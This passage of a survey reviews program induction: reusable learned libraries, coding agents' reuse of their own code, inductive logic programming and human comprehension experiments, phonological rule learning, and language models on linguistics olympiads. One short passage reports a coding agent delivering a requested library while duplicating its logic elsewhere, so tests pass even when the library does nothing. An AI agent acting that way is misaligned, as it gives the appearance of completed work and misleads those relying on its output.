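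The benefit sometimes remains when computing budgets are equal. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, EvoLib, beats strong alternatives in mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks with the same amount of computing. EvoLib stores functions, worked sub-problems and written lessons about mistakes. It decides which items to keep using by comparing the average score of attempts that had an item in the prompt with the average of those that did not. This is closer to measuring an item's value than counting how often it comes up, although the model scores its own work.

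### Arithmetic in a taught order

Reuse is easiest to see in a learner that relies heavily on it. In *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic*, Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel (2026) start with a machine whose knowledge base is empty and teach it one concept at a time. The machine can write only simple facts and rules with exactly two conditions, so anything complicated has to refer to something already in its knowledge base.

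It first learns to pick out and compare parts of a pair, then the names of the numbers and which number follows which. From these it builds a rule that moves one unit from the second number of a pair to the first. Addition repeats that rule until the second number is zero: (2, 3) becomes (3, 2), then (4, 1), then (5, 0). The examples for addition consist of three correct sums and two wrong ones. For multiplication, the machine treats 3 × 2 as three containers of two, and empties them one by one into a remainder:

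$$((3,2),0)\rightarrow((2,2),2)\rightarrow((1,2),4)\rightarrow((0,2),6)$$

The multiplication rule calls two earlier rules, one that sets the remainder to zero and one that repeats the emptying step. Because the rules are logical relations, the program also runs backwards and can list the pairs of numbers that multiply to six.

As the library grows, the machine has more possible rules to search. Each new rule combines two predicates, chosen from the *n* in the library or the one being learned, and fills four places with any of three variables. That gives 81(*n* + 1)² possible rules: 9,801 with ten predicates in the library, and 443,556 with 73, roughly the number the machine had learned before its first recursive rule. Several of the later tasks took around 100,000 candidates. Doubling the library roughly quadruples the search, unless the additions also make the solutions easier to express.

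Magiera and colleagues acknowledge that the curriculum moves much of the hard work from the learner to the teacher. Every lesson is there because a later one needs it. Their result shows that cumulative learning can work when somebody has planned the lessons, but not that a learner can find reusable ideas in unsorted problems.

### Programs stored as neural networks

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, store each program as a small network instead of as code. Training adjusts the network's weights and also switches its connections on or off. Once a checker has accepted a network, the system freezes it and can feed its output into later networks. The 14 tasks concern family relations and paths through graphs. For example, one network works out whether a path of at most six steps joins two points. The formula extracted from it reads

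$$R_4(x,y)\ \lor\ \exists z\,[R_2(x,z)\land R_4(z,y)]$$

where *R*₂ and *R*₄ are earlier networks for paths of at most two and at most four steps. A path of up to six steps is either short enough for *R*₄ or splits into a part for each. Hara and Watanabe proved that this formula is right for every finite graph of the permitted kind, not just for the ones they tested.

The researchers also directly tested whether the networks that had to build on earlier ones depended on them. In all 37 accepted networks of this kind, switching off any single required component increased the errors, but passing this test was a condition of acceptance. The other 23 of the 60 attempts at these tasks failed. The researchers also chose which earlier networks each task should use, and blocked access to the original data where those networks were sufficient. The checker already had the correct rule, and training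 used 1,024 labelled structures per task, so this is evidence about composing learned programs, not about learning them from a few examples.

| System | Examples per task | Prepared beforehand | Search cost | Reading or reuse tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO-Prover | None; a theorem and an informal proof | Pretrained model, proof checker, some starting lemmas | 100 attempts per problem, plus the evolver | Reuse, by the auditors |
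| TroVE | None; a question in words | Pretrained model, Python | 15 programs per question | People checking solutions; reuse, by the auditors |
| Minimalist Machine | Five for addition | Rule format and an ordered curriculum | Up to about 100,000 candidates per concept | Reuse visible in the rules; no comparison without it |
| Hara and Watanabe's networks | 1,024 labelled structures | Logical operations, chosen dependencies, the target rule in the checker | Typically 25,000 to 50,000 training updates per attempt | Reuse, by switching components off |

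### Coding agents and their own earlier work

Coding agents, language models that edit files and run programs, have many chances to reuse existing code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 chains of five related tasks each in real Python projects. For each task, they listed the existing functions that a reference solution calls and measured the share that the agent's solution also called.

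At the second task, agents called 83.9% of the relevant functions they had written themselves, but by the fifth they called only 69.1%. They had nearly always opened the relevant code, so they were not failing to find it. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained a function that largely repeated the logic of an existing one, while the share of tests passed hardly changed. The reuse measure is a little harsh because it also penalizes agents for a different but sensible design, though that wouldn't explain the duplicated logic.

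One agent reused 67.8% of its own functions when it was given a short list of their names and what they did, compared with 30.0% when it had no notes on its earlier work and 29.2% when it had the functions' complete source code. The short list also came with explicit encouragement to reuse functions, which the source code did not, so some of the difference may come from that instruction.

In *SEAR* (2026), by contrast, robot-programming agents reused some learned skills. Agents using one model, Opus, imported 202 skills a total of 660 times. But a tenth of the skills accounted for 40% to 68% of uses, and most skills in the libraries were never used. With another model, Kimi K3, the library lowered success by 26 points over the first seven steps of the curriculum, so a short experiment would have made it look harmful. From step 28 onwards, it raised success by 24 to 35 points.

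### What to record besides accuracy

Counting retrievals is the easiest way to measure reuse and the least informative. In *LAGO* (2026), agents took 79% to 86% of their sub-procedures from a library, but the paper cautions that this measures "retrieval activity, not the causal value of retrieved content". LEGO-Prover would have done well if only retrievals were counted. A fair test has to record which stored functions appear in successful solutions, which task each came from, and how many different tasks used it.

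A test of reuse also has to show that the function does something. *Building to the Test* (2026) replaces a library function with one that does nothing, then reruns the program's tests. In one case, the same 29 tests passed before and after, because the agent had delivered a library and then written a second copy of the logic elsewhere. If the tests fail, that shows only that the finished program depends on the function. Finding out whether the library helped requires having the system attempt the task again without it, with the same model and total budget.

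That budget should include the compute used to build and search the library. A library that takes 1,000 model calls to build and saves two calls per task breaks even after 500 tasks, so the report should also include the number of later tasks. Measures of code length should count the library too. In *Super Library Agent* (2026), a shared library cut the code for a group of applications from 8,256 lines to 7,317, including the library. But the total description length, which DreamCoder's compression is meant to reduce, rose slightly from 29,291 to 29,427.

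Results for individual tasks matter too, because an average can hide declines on some of them. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a full library raised the success rate of a robot system called ASPIRE from 4.7% to 30.5% on one benchmark. But on one of the tasks, success fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90. The survey also recommends retesting old skills after a change of robot or camera to see how many still work.

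A low reuse count means little unless the tasks share functions that could be reused. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) propose generating problems from a known library, so that researchers know in advance which functions the tasks share and can check how many of them a system finds.

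## Whether people understand the learned programs

Few of the systems described so far were tested to see whether people understand their programs. The main exception is inductive logic programming, the branch of the field that learns if-then rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, say that people can easily read such rules because logic resembles natural language. In several experiments since 2018, researchers have given participants learned rules and measured what the participants could do with them.

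### Learning what a grandparent is

*A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) gives an example based on a small family. The background facts are that a is the father of b and c, b is the father of d and e, i is the mother of a, c is the mother of f and g, and f is the mother of h. The positive examples are the family's seven grandparent pairs, such as (a, d) and (c, h). The eight negative examples include (a, b), who are father and child, and (b, c), who are siblings.

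Aleph, one of the most popular systems, learns one rule at a time. It picks a positive example and collects the facts connected with it, which limit the conditions it will consider. It then starts with a rule with no conditions and adds conditions to make it stricter.

| X is a grandparent of Y if… | Positive examples covered | Negative examples covered |
|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 7 | 8 |
| X is the father of Z | 4 | 2 |
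| X is the father of Z, and Z is the father of Y | 2 | 0 |

The last rule covers no wrong pairs, so Aleph can keep it. It sets aside the two pairs the rule covers and starts again with the other five. This eventually produces three more rules, in which the person in the middle is a father's daughter, a mother's son or a mother's daughter. Only one pair, (c, h), supports the rule for a mother's daughter.

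Some systems can also invent a predicate, meaning a relation that appears in neither the facts nor the examples. They can find a shorter definition:

```
grandparent(X, Y)  if  inv(X, Z) and inv(Z, Y)
inv(X, Y)          if  mother(X, Y)
inv(X, Y)          if  father(X, Y)
```

Here "inv" stands for what a person would call "parent". With it, defining grandparent takes three rules instead of four, and defining great-grandparent takes three instead of eight. Inventing "inv" can also make up for a missing example. Without (c, h), nothing would lead Aleph to learn that a mother's mother is a grandparent. The definition with "inv" would still be shorter than the three remaining separate rules, and it covers the missing case.

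Invention is difficult because the system has to decide when a new relation is worth having, how many things it should relate, and whether to keep it. Aleph cannot do it. Metagol, a newer system, narrows the options with templates such as "P(X, Y) if Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y)", and searches for relations to put in place of P, Q and R. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, give the size of this search. With *m* templates, *p* relations and at most *j* conditions per rule, the number of possible programs with *n* rules is at most

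$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

In the family example, two templates and four relations (counting "inv") allow up to 128 versions of each rule, or about 2.1 million three-rule programs. Without "inv", the same templates allow only 54 versions of each rule, but the definition needs four rules, so there are about 8.5 million possible programs. The invented relation therefore makes the definition easier to find as well as shorter.

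### Michie's test

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches it to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data. By Michie's highest standard, a program is understandable if reading it improves people's answers on new cases:

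$$\text{effect} = \text{score after reading the learned program} - \text{score after studying the examples}$$

The effect can be negative.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, reported the first demonstration that a system could meet this standard. They tested 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog, a logic programming language. They disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry with fictitious substances so that the students wouldn't recognise it. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from a few test results, and only one student succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After reading the four rules that Metagol had learned, the same students averaged 5.24, an improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations.

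Some of that improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. But the second group, which did an unrelated task and then went straight to the rules, averaged 4.33 on its only test, more than one standard deviation above the students who had seen only the examples. The experiment is good evidence that people can apply a short learned rule that they could not find themselves. Participants did not have to notice a fault in the rule or change it, and people who can't read Prolog might do much worse.

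Another experiment in the same paper tested what makes a logic program easier to understand. It involved 78 students and four family relations, each named "p". Some students saw familiar names for the other relations, such as "mother", while others saw "q1" and "q2", and the familiar names helped. Students who worked out that "p" meant grandparent scored 6.56 out of seven, and those who gave a wrong name scored 5.04. For "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, the scores were 5.75 and 3.08, and only 32 students named it correctly. However, students who were better at answering the questions may simply have been better at recognising the relation.

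The invented relation helped readers much less than it helps a search for programs. It shortened the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but scores rose only among students who were given no familiar names and had not been told to think of a name first. That rise, about 1.6 points, was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Perhaps a shorter program saves little effort if the reader must work out what "p1" means.

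### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues tested learned rules for a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players capture territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three pieces of the same resource. A system called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these into text and pictures. The rules depend on how many "pairs" each player has. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. To win in three, the player should first make a move that creates exactly one pair. After the opponent's reply, the player should have no pairs left but be able to win in two.

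The main comparison had 58 online participants, 29 in each group, all with middling scores on an initial test. Everyone practised on nine positions and saw the correct moves, but only one group saw the explanations. Each participant then answered 15 more questions. The explanations improved results on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and made no difference on one-move wins. Performance on three-move wins fell after the explanations (p = 0.005).

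Ai and colleagues propose two conditions to account for this pattern:

- **Harm:** a learned theory makes people worse when the space of possible theories it belongs to is too large for them to search. MIPlain's four templates and two main relations allow 32 versions of each rule. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated that the online group could manage two rules (about 1,000 possible programs) and a student group four (about a million). The three-move strategy needs seven, which allows 34 billion. People may then learn only part of the strategy and apply it wrongly.
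- **No benefit:** a theory does not help if applying it takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem without it. The researchers measure this work by counting the symbols a person would have to keep track of. The one-move rule amounts to "find a move that wins", which people do anyway, whereas counting pairs in the two-move rule saves them from looking ahead.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. The estimate of how many rules people can manage came from participants in the same experiments, so the results could hardly have contradicted it. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and the performance comparison included only nine people from the student group. The basic result still matters for program induction, because people got worse after studying three-move rules that were correct.

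Long programs may be easier to learn in parts. The researchers' follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), taught people in stages, and the explanations helped them rediscover merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm.

### Explanations and code from language models

In those trials, experts had to write or adjust the explanations for each new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025). A logic learner called Hopper produced programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, where the best strategy is to choose tests that split the possible locations as evenly as possible. Language models explained the programs in plain English, and other models rated the explanations.

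The researchers analysed data from 144 people. Forty had no explanation, 62 had one written by the models, and 42 had a short one written by an expert. Participants then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Among the 56 people who had started well, those with the expert's explanation did about one standard deviation better on circuits than either of the other groups. This was an exploratory subgroup comparison, so it needs repeating. It is clearer that the model judges were a poor guide to what helps people, since they had rated the model-written explanations, which did not help, above the templates that worked in earlier trials. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may explain better, but only another trial with people could show that.

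| System | Examples per task | Prepared beforehand | Search | Reading or reuse tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metagol, disguised grandparent relation | A few positive and negative cases | Background facts and rule templates | Up to about 2 million three-rule programs for the family version | Reading: large improvement |
| MIPlain, Island Game | Positions from games it played | Legal moves, a test for wins, pair counting and four templates | Up to 32 versions of each rule | Reading: helped on two-move wins, harmed on three-move wins |
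| Hopper, fault finding | One circuit for each program | Background relations and a planned sequence of five programs | Five searches, each building on earlier programs | Reading: no benefit from model-written explanations |

Ordinary code can also be hard to check. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) studied 35 students, academics and software developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with a language model's help, and only read the description of a third. The experimenter then planted errors in all three methods, and the participants had to find them without running the code.

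| Code | Errors found | Adjusted time per error | Share of marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to program induction, because users have not seen a machine-found program before. People missed a third of the errors in a single method, even when they had a description of what it should do. Ten participants also said they had checked the model's code only superficially, and one of them described being done once the tests passed.

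Oertel and colleagues summarise other recent studies of people who delegate programming. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, and those who used AI assistance did worse on a later quiz than those who did not. Balepur and colleagues found that students who built a website with a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than students who had used a chatbot.

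### What readability allows

Even so, the user of a short program in familiar terms can try it on new cases, edit it, and sometimes prove something about it. Deleting the rule about mothers from the three-rule definition, for example, turns it into a definition of a father's father. The user can also prove that the three-rule definition agrees with the four separate rules for every possible family, because each "inv" stands for either "mother" or "father", and expanding it gives exactly those four rules. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes tools that let non-programmers do some of these things, for instance by showing the code as editable blocks.

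A learned program is harder to understand when it is long or calls functions with names like "inv1". Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, hid the names of relations in several sets of rules and asked seven language models to supply new ones. GPT-4o and o3-mini named all the family relations and almost all the arithmetic ones correctly, while the weakest models got hardly any right. For a set of chemistry rules with 24 hidden names, the researchers could not tell whether the suggestions were good without an expert. Family relations and arithmetic are easy cases because the right words already exist and the models have seen them many times. People would most need a name for a new concept, but they would also find it hardest to notice if that name was wrong.

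Fourteen people scored the suggested names but did not have to use the renamed rules, so the study does not show whether the names improve understanding. Wrong names could make it worse, because a reader who trusts a name has little reason to look at the code. LILO's language model gave some functions misleading names.

### A readable program and a readable choice

A person may understand a program and still not know why the system chose it over the others that fit. With Aleph, they can reconstruct the choice from the rules it tried, the negative examples that ruled some of them out, and its scoring formula. When a neural network proposes the program, the reasons are somewhere in its weights. A language model can write a justification, but that is also generated text and may not describe what produced the program.

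Being able to read a program doesn't explain why the system chose it, which matters most when many programs fit the few examples given. For instance, reversing a list and swapping its first and last items both turn [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1]. The program that reverses the list is easy to read, but it doesn't show why a network would rank it above the one that swaps the ends.

An opaque system for proposing programs arguably does no harm if the programs can be checked. Isabelle, for example, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. This argument is convincing when there is a complete specification to check against. It is much weaker when the only check is the few examples the system has already seen, since many of the CodeARC programs that fitted all their examples were wrong.

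Fresh examples are a better check, because they test a program the same way however it was produced. But a program wrong on 10% of inputs still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing ten random tests. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 tests, or 299 for a program wrong on 1% of inputs. Someone has to supply the right answer for each test, so checking a program could easily take more examples than learning it.

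Random tests also reveal little about how a program handles inputs unlike those the tests are drawn from. The Flash Fill prototype that counted slashes instead of looking for the "pictures" folder got every row right. More rows from the same website might never have exposed the mistake, but a person reading the program could have spotted it immediately.

### Searching in a language that nobody wrote

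Some systems make the search easier but don't allow this kind of inspection. A conventional search has to try separate programs, because there is usually no halfway point between "reverse" and "sort". *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) presents the Neural Language Interpreter, which learns its own vocabulary of instructions from input-output examples, along with a network that carries them out one at a time. During the search, each step of a program can be a blend, say 80% of one instruction and 20% of another. The system can therefore calculate which small changes to the blends would bring the output closer to the examples, and improve the program by gradient ascent from several starting guesses.

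In one test, the system trained on tasks that shift a sequence by one to five places, then had to learn shifts of six to ten. Its first guesses were all wrong, as were the answers of a network that received the examples as context. Sampling more guesses raised accuracy to 10%. Macfarlane and colleagues describe the results of gradient search on this kind of task as strong.

The instructions have no names, and their meaning depends on the weights of the network that executes them. The search gradually pushes each step towards a single instruction, but the system runs the final program with any blend of instructions that remains, because rounding each step to one instruction could change the result. A person can test such a program on new inputs, but reading it would not reveal a mistake like counting slashes. Running an instruction alone on many inputs might show what it does, and this would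 be easier because training encourages the system to reuse a small set of instructions.

Gradient search can also produce readable rules. *ANDRE* (2026) describes a differentiable rule learner that finds the same four grandparent rules as the family example, written in terms of "mother" and "father". These rules are readable because people supplied the relations and their names.

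## Sound rules in human languages

Phonologists, the linguists who study how languages organise sounds, have long written their theories as short lists of rules. If a system learned such rules from word forms, experts could compare them with their own analyses. Ellis, Albright and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* and tested it on 70 datasets from 58 languages. The datasets came from textbooks, whose authors had already selected and tidied the words.

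### One ending, three pronunciations

English speakers end "dogs" with a z sound, "cats" with an s, and "horses" with a weak vowel (written ə) followed by z. A learner could store all three endings and record which one each noun takes, or more briefly, store only the ending z and two rules. The first rule inserts ə between two hissing sounds, such as s and z, at the end of a word. The second turns z into s after a voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal cords).

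| Word | Stem and ending | After the first rule | After the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | dag + z | dagz | dagz |
| cats | kæt + z | kætz | kæts |
| horses | hɔrs + z | hɔrsəz | hɔrsəz |

The order of the rules matters. If the second rule applied first, it would turn hɔrs + z into hɔrss, and the first rule would then produce the wrong form, hɔrsəs.

Sometimes the stem doesn't appear in the table. In Serbo-Croatian, "clear" is *yasan* in the masculine and *yasna* in the feminine, and the feminine ending is *-a*. If the stem were *yasan*, the feminine would be *yasana*. Both forms fit if the stem is *yasn* and a rule inserts *a* between two consonants at the end of a word. The learner has to find the stems and the rules together, because a different stem calls for different rules.

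Each entry in a dataset pairs a pronunciation *f* with a meaning *m*, such as "clear, feminine". The system looks for a set of ordered rules *T* and a lexicon *L* of stems, prefixes and suffixes:

$$\underset{T,\,L}{\arg\max}\;P(T,L)\prod_{(f,m)}\mathbf{1}\big[f=T(\text{prefix}+\text{stem}+\text{suffix})\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the rules turn the assembled pieces into exactly the right pronunciation and 0 otherwise, so a single unexplained word eliminates a grammar. The prior *P*(*T*, *L*) is higher when the lexicon is compact and the rules are few and simple.

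### Rules as programs, solved in stages

A grammar here is a program that applies its rules to a word one after another. The language describes each sound by yes-or-no features, such as whether it is voiced or nasal, and the rules refer to these features. The English devoicing rule is

$$[-\text{sonorant}]\rightarrow[-\text{voice}]\;/\;[-\text{voice},\,-\text{sonorant}]\;\_\_\;\#$$

Sonorants are vowels and resonant consonants such as m and l. The part after the slash gives the context, where the blank marks the sound that changes and # marks the end of the word. The rule makes a non-sonorant voiceless at the end of a word if the sound before it is a voiceless non-sonorant. It also turns wɔkd into wɔkt, the pronunciation of "walked", and it covers "cups" and "cliffs" even if the table contains only "cats".

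A rule can also skip over any number of sounds. Turkish plurals require such a rule because the vowel in the ending depends on the vowel in the stem, with consonants in between. For example, "hand" is el and "hands" is eller, but "bell" is tʃan and "bells" is tʃanlar.

This flexibility makes the search hard. Suppose there are ten features, and each of a rule's four parts can require a feature, exclude it or ignore it. That gives 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, ways to fill in one rule. Ellis and colleagues used Sketch, a program synthesizer that translates the problem into true-or-false constraints and passes them to a solver. Given enough time, Sketch finds the smallest grammar that fits the data, up to a chosen number of rules. But in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and it could not handle the larger datasets.

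The system therefore solves each problem in stages. It starts with no rules and looks for the first words that its current grammar gets wrong. It then finds the smallest change that would explain those words and all the earlier ones, and picks the most probable grammar it can reach with a change no larger than that. On the English plurals, it could begin with "dogs", which needs only the ending z. It would then have to add the devoicing rule to explain "cats", and put the vowel rule before it to explain "horses". Each search is far smaller than a search for the whole grammar, but the system is no longer guaranteed to find the most probable grammar overall, because it can get stuck with one that no small change improves.

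### How much it solved

The datasets came from three phonology textbooks and had tens to hundreds of words each, well above the "five to ten examples" in DreamCoder's general claim. But each dataset has to determine a whole lexicon and several rules, so its word count overstates how much data each rule needs.

The system recovered the textbook's entire lexicon in 60% of the problems and most of it in 79%. For Somali, it found a partly correct set of rules that left 20% of the data unexplained. Sixteen of the 70 problems were of a generally easier kind, in which the learner is given pairs of related sounds. The learner has to work out which sound in each pair is basic and where the other appears.

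Ellis and colleagues used the lexicon as a proxy for the rules, because any rules that generate all the data from the right stems must behave like the textbook's rules on that data. They also graded the rules for 15 randomly chosen problems, with Albright as the professional linguist. When the lexicon was entirely correct, the system nearly always had all the correct rules and seldom any extra ones. This is fairly good evidence that the rules are readable, since someone had to compare each one with a known answer. But Albright was one of the paper's authors, and nobody tested whether other readers could use the rules. A matching lexicon also doesn't directly show how well the rules would work on words outside the table.

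The system got fewer stems right when its features were replaced with a more basic set from the first half of one of the textbooks. With no features and no ability to skip over sounds, it could solve only the simplest problems. It also did worse when it built the whole grammar at once instead of in stages.

The main rival was SyPhon, a 2019 system designed to be fast enough for linguists to use interactively. It takes seconds or minutes, while Ellis and colleagues' system took 3.6 hours on average, with 40 processor cores available. SyPhon is faster because it treats the stems and the individual rules as largely independent and excludes rules that act at a distance, but it failed on 76% of the datasets.

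Ellis and colleagues' system came closer to learning from a handful of examples when it was tested on the invented languages that psychologists use to study infants. In one language, every word has three syllables and the last two are the same, as in "wofefe". The system learned to give new words that fit this pattern a higher probability than words like "wofewo". After one example, many grammars remained plausible, but three examples favored the right one much more clearly. For these experiments, however, the researchers added syllables to the rule language, which they had not done for the textbook problems. Without syllables, the system needed more examples and learned to copy individual sounds.

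### A prior shared across languages

Phonologists who meet a new language already know which rules are likely. Many languages make consonants voiceless at the end of a word, for instance, and almost none make them voiced there. Ellis and colleagues had their system learn such tendencies from 30 of the 70 problems without showing it the solutions.

The system alternates between two steps. First, it finds up to 100 good grammars for each dataset under the current prior. Then it compares the grammars' rules, keeping the parts that recur and leaving a gap where they differ, much as DreamCoder found "map" by comparing two list programs. This produces rule templates, each with a probability. The templates change how probable each rule is, but not which rules the system can write.

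The system learned 21 templates. Some match patterns that linguists already knew, including vowel harmony (the Turkish pattern) and spirantization, in which consonants like b or d become fricatives, such as v, near vowels. When Ellis and colleagues reran the hardest problems with the templates, the system solved 31% more of each problem on average. In one case, it found six interacting rules that explained all the data. When the system had solved each language separately, its rules were too narrow for Koasati, too broad for Turkish and essentially unrelated to the right pattern for Tibetan.

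The gain is direct evidence that knowledge from some tasks can help with others, which was hard to find in LEGO-Prover and TroVE. However, the 70 problems included the 30 used for training, so the test wasn't limited to unseen languages.

### How far this goes beyond made-up data

Nobody invented these languages to suit the learner, and a general search could learn rules that linguists devised over decades. That makes the study a harder test than DreamCoder's automatically generated text tasks, though it leaves out much of the difficulty of real language.

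A textbook problem isolates a few patterns, chosen because its author knew a rule would explain them. A system that has to explain every word by rule would have serious trouble with irregular forms. If someone added "feet" to the English table, the system would have to invent a rule for it or fail.

Even carefully selected examples can contain an accidental pattern. In one Polish problem, every stem happened to contain the vowel o or u. The system's best grammar was correct, but one of the alternatives left these vowels out of the stems and used a rule to insert them. Ellis and colleagues suggest using such alternatives to find faults in a dataset.

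The designers also supplied the features of sounds, the form of the rules and the grammatical labels. Where nouns fall into classes that take different endings, the data include the class of each noun, which a child would have to work out. The system can only join prefixes, stems and suffixes, so it cannot handle Tagalog, which forms some words by copying syllables. Ellis and colleagues add that a language's full sound system is larger and more intricate than any of these problems, and that syntax and meaning would need richer rule languages and faster search. They also note that scientists invent concepts, such as force, and propose experiments, which their system does not do.

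### Language models on similar puzzles

A language model can attempt these puzzles without a special rule language. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) has models write Python programs for sound laws, the ordered changes that turned an ancestral language's words into those of its descendants. One law in the history of Huishu added k to words ending in i or u. The paper also tries fine-tuning the models on invented sound laws, much as Li and Ellis did with invented text-editing problems.

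Finding which sounds change is easier than finding when they change. A later version of *Large Linguistic Models* (2023) gave models 40 words from an invented language and asked them to state the rule in phonologists' notation. The models often identified the right sounds, perhaps because the prompt had listed the candidates, but only OpenAI's o1 identified the context for the change correctly in most tasks. Without the context, a rule can't be applied to new words. For example, forming the plural of a new English word requires knowing when z becomes s.

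Most other tests use problems from linguistics olympiads, where school students infer how an unfamiliar language works from a few words or sentences. Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *UNVEILING*, analysed 629 such problems in 41 languages and found that models did poorly, especially when words had many parts. Splitting the words into their parts beforehand helped. According to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), o1 did well mainly on languages with plentiful text, such as Italian and Finnish, so it may have been translating from memory. *LingBench++* (2025) points out that these benchmarks usually check only the final answers, not the rules behind them.

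*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both issues. It gave models the five individual problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published. Members of the official jury then graded five AI systems using the students' marking schemes, which give separate points for answers and for each rule stated in the explanation.

| System | Jury's total, out of 100 | Sound and spelling problem (Yup'ik), out of 20 | Automatic score, answers only |
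|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 13 | 56.4 |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 | 4.5 | 33.5 |
| Winner of a contest for small models | 5.9 | 0.8 | 19.8 |
| Another entry in that contest | 2.5 | 1 | 14.6 |

The lowest gold-medal score was 70, and Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among 255 students. It lost only 1.5 points on the Yup'ik problem, so it must have stated most of the rules correctly as well as giving the right forms. When the researchers removed the language names and background information, its automatic score fell from 60.1 to 57.2 (without the usual clean-up of its answers), which is well within the noise. They did not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because it requires data retention, so the best available model might have done better.

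However, the jury found that students tended to give one compact analysis of a whole problem, while models reasoned from one question to the next and sometimes contradicted themselves. The prompt contributed to this by requiring a separate explanation for each question. In a problem on Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini first proposed that the names of objects came from doubling colour words. When a later question was directly about colour words, it switched to the correct account, in which some colour words come from doubling.

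Gemini also misidentified a verb stem in Komnzo, another language of Papua New Guinea. It took the stem for "call" to be *näs* instead of *s*, and then needed an extra rule to remove the *n* in some forms. This is the same trade-off as with *yasan* and *yasn*, and a prior that favours short grammars would count against Gemini's version. No model isolated *a*, a piece of the Komnzo verb that appears in the non-recent past.

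| System | Examples per task | Prepared beforehand | Search cost | Reading or reuse tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues, sound rules | Tens to hundreds of words | Sound features, rule format and grammatical labels; templates from 30 problems in one version | 3.6 hours on average, with 40 cores available | Experts graded rules for 15 problems; templates helped on the hardest problems |
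| Claude Opus 4.8, olympiad | One problem sheet | General training | Up to 128,000 tokens per answer | Jury graded the stated rules; no test of reuse |

The data in an olympiad problem are always enough to find the rule. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) reports that when models cannot recognise a language, they struggle to infer its grammatical features and fall back on those most common across the world's languages. The templates of Ellis and colleagues also favour common patterns, but their system counts typicality in a grammar's favour only if the grammar reproduces the words. A language model that only reads the data has no such check. The 2026 paper suggests giving models tools for the mechanical part of the work, such as aligning words and counting word orders.

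## Noisy measurements and the choices of people and animals

The system that learned sound rules rejects any grammar that gets even one word wrong. That works for a textbook table, but in real data people mislabel examples, instruments give wrong readings, and an animal may choose differently when it faces the same options twice. If 10% of yes/no outputs are wrong, the true rule matches all of the outputs in ten examples only 35% of the time. A learner that requires a perfect match will usually reject the true rule and accept a longer one that also reproduces the mistakes.

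### What an error costs

A learner can allow for noise by adding up two costs, the bits needed to write down the program and the bits needed to record the outputs for someone who already has the program:

$$\text{total cost} = -\log_2 P(\text{program}) - \log_2 P(\text{examples}\mid\text{program})$$

These are the two factors of Bayes' rule, converted to bits, so the program with the fewest total bits is also the most probable. Suppose a task has ten yes/no outputs and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. An output that agrees with the program adds −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and one that disagrees adds −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits.

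| | Program | Outputs that agree | Outputs that disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, one error | 15 bits | 1.37 bits | 3.32 bits | 19.7 bits |
| Wrong rule, no errors | 19 bits | 1.52 bits | 0 | 20.5 bits |

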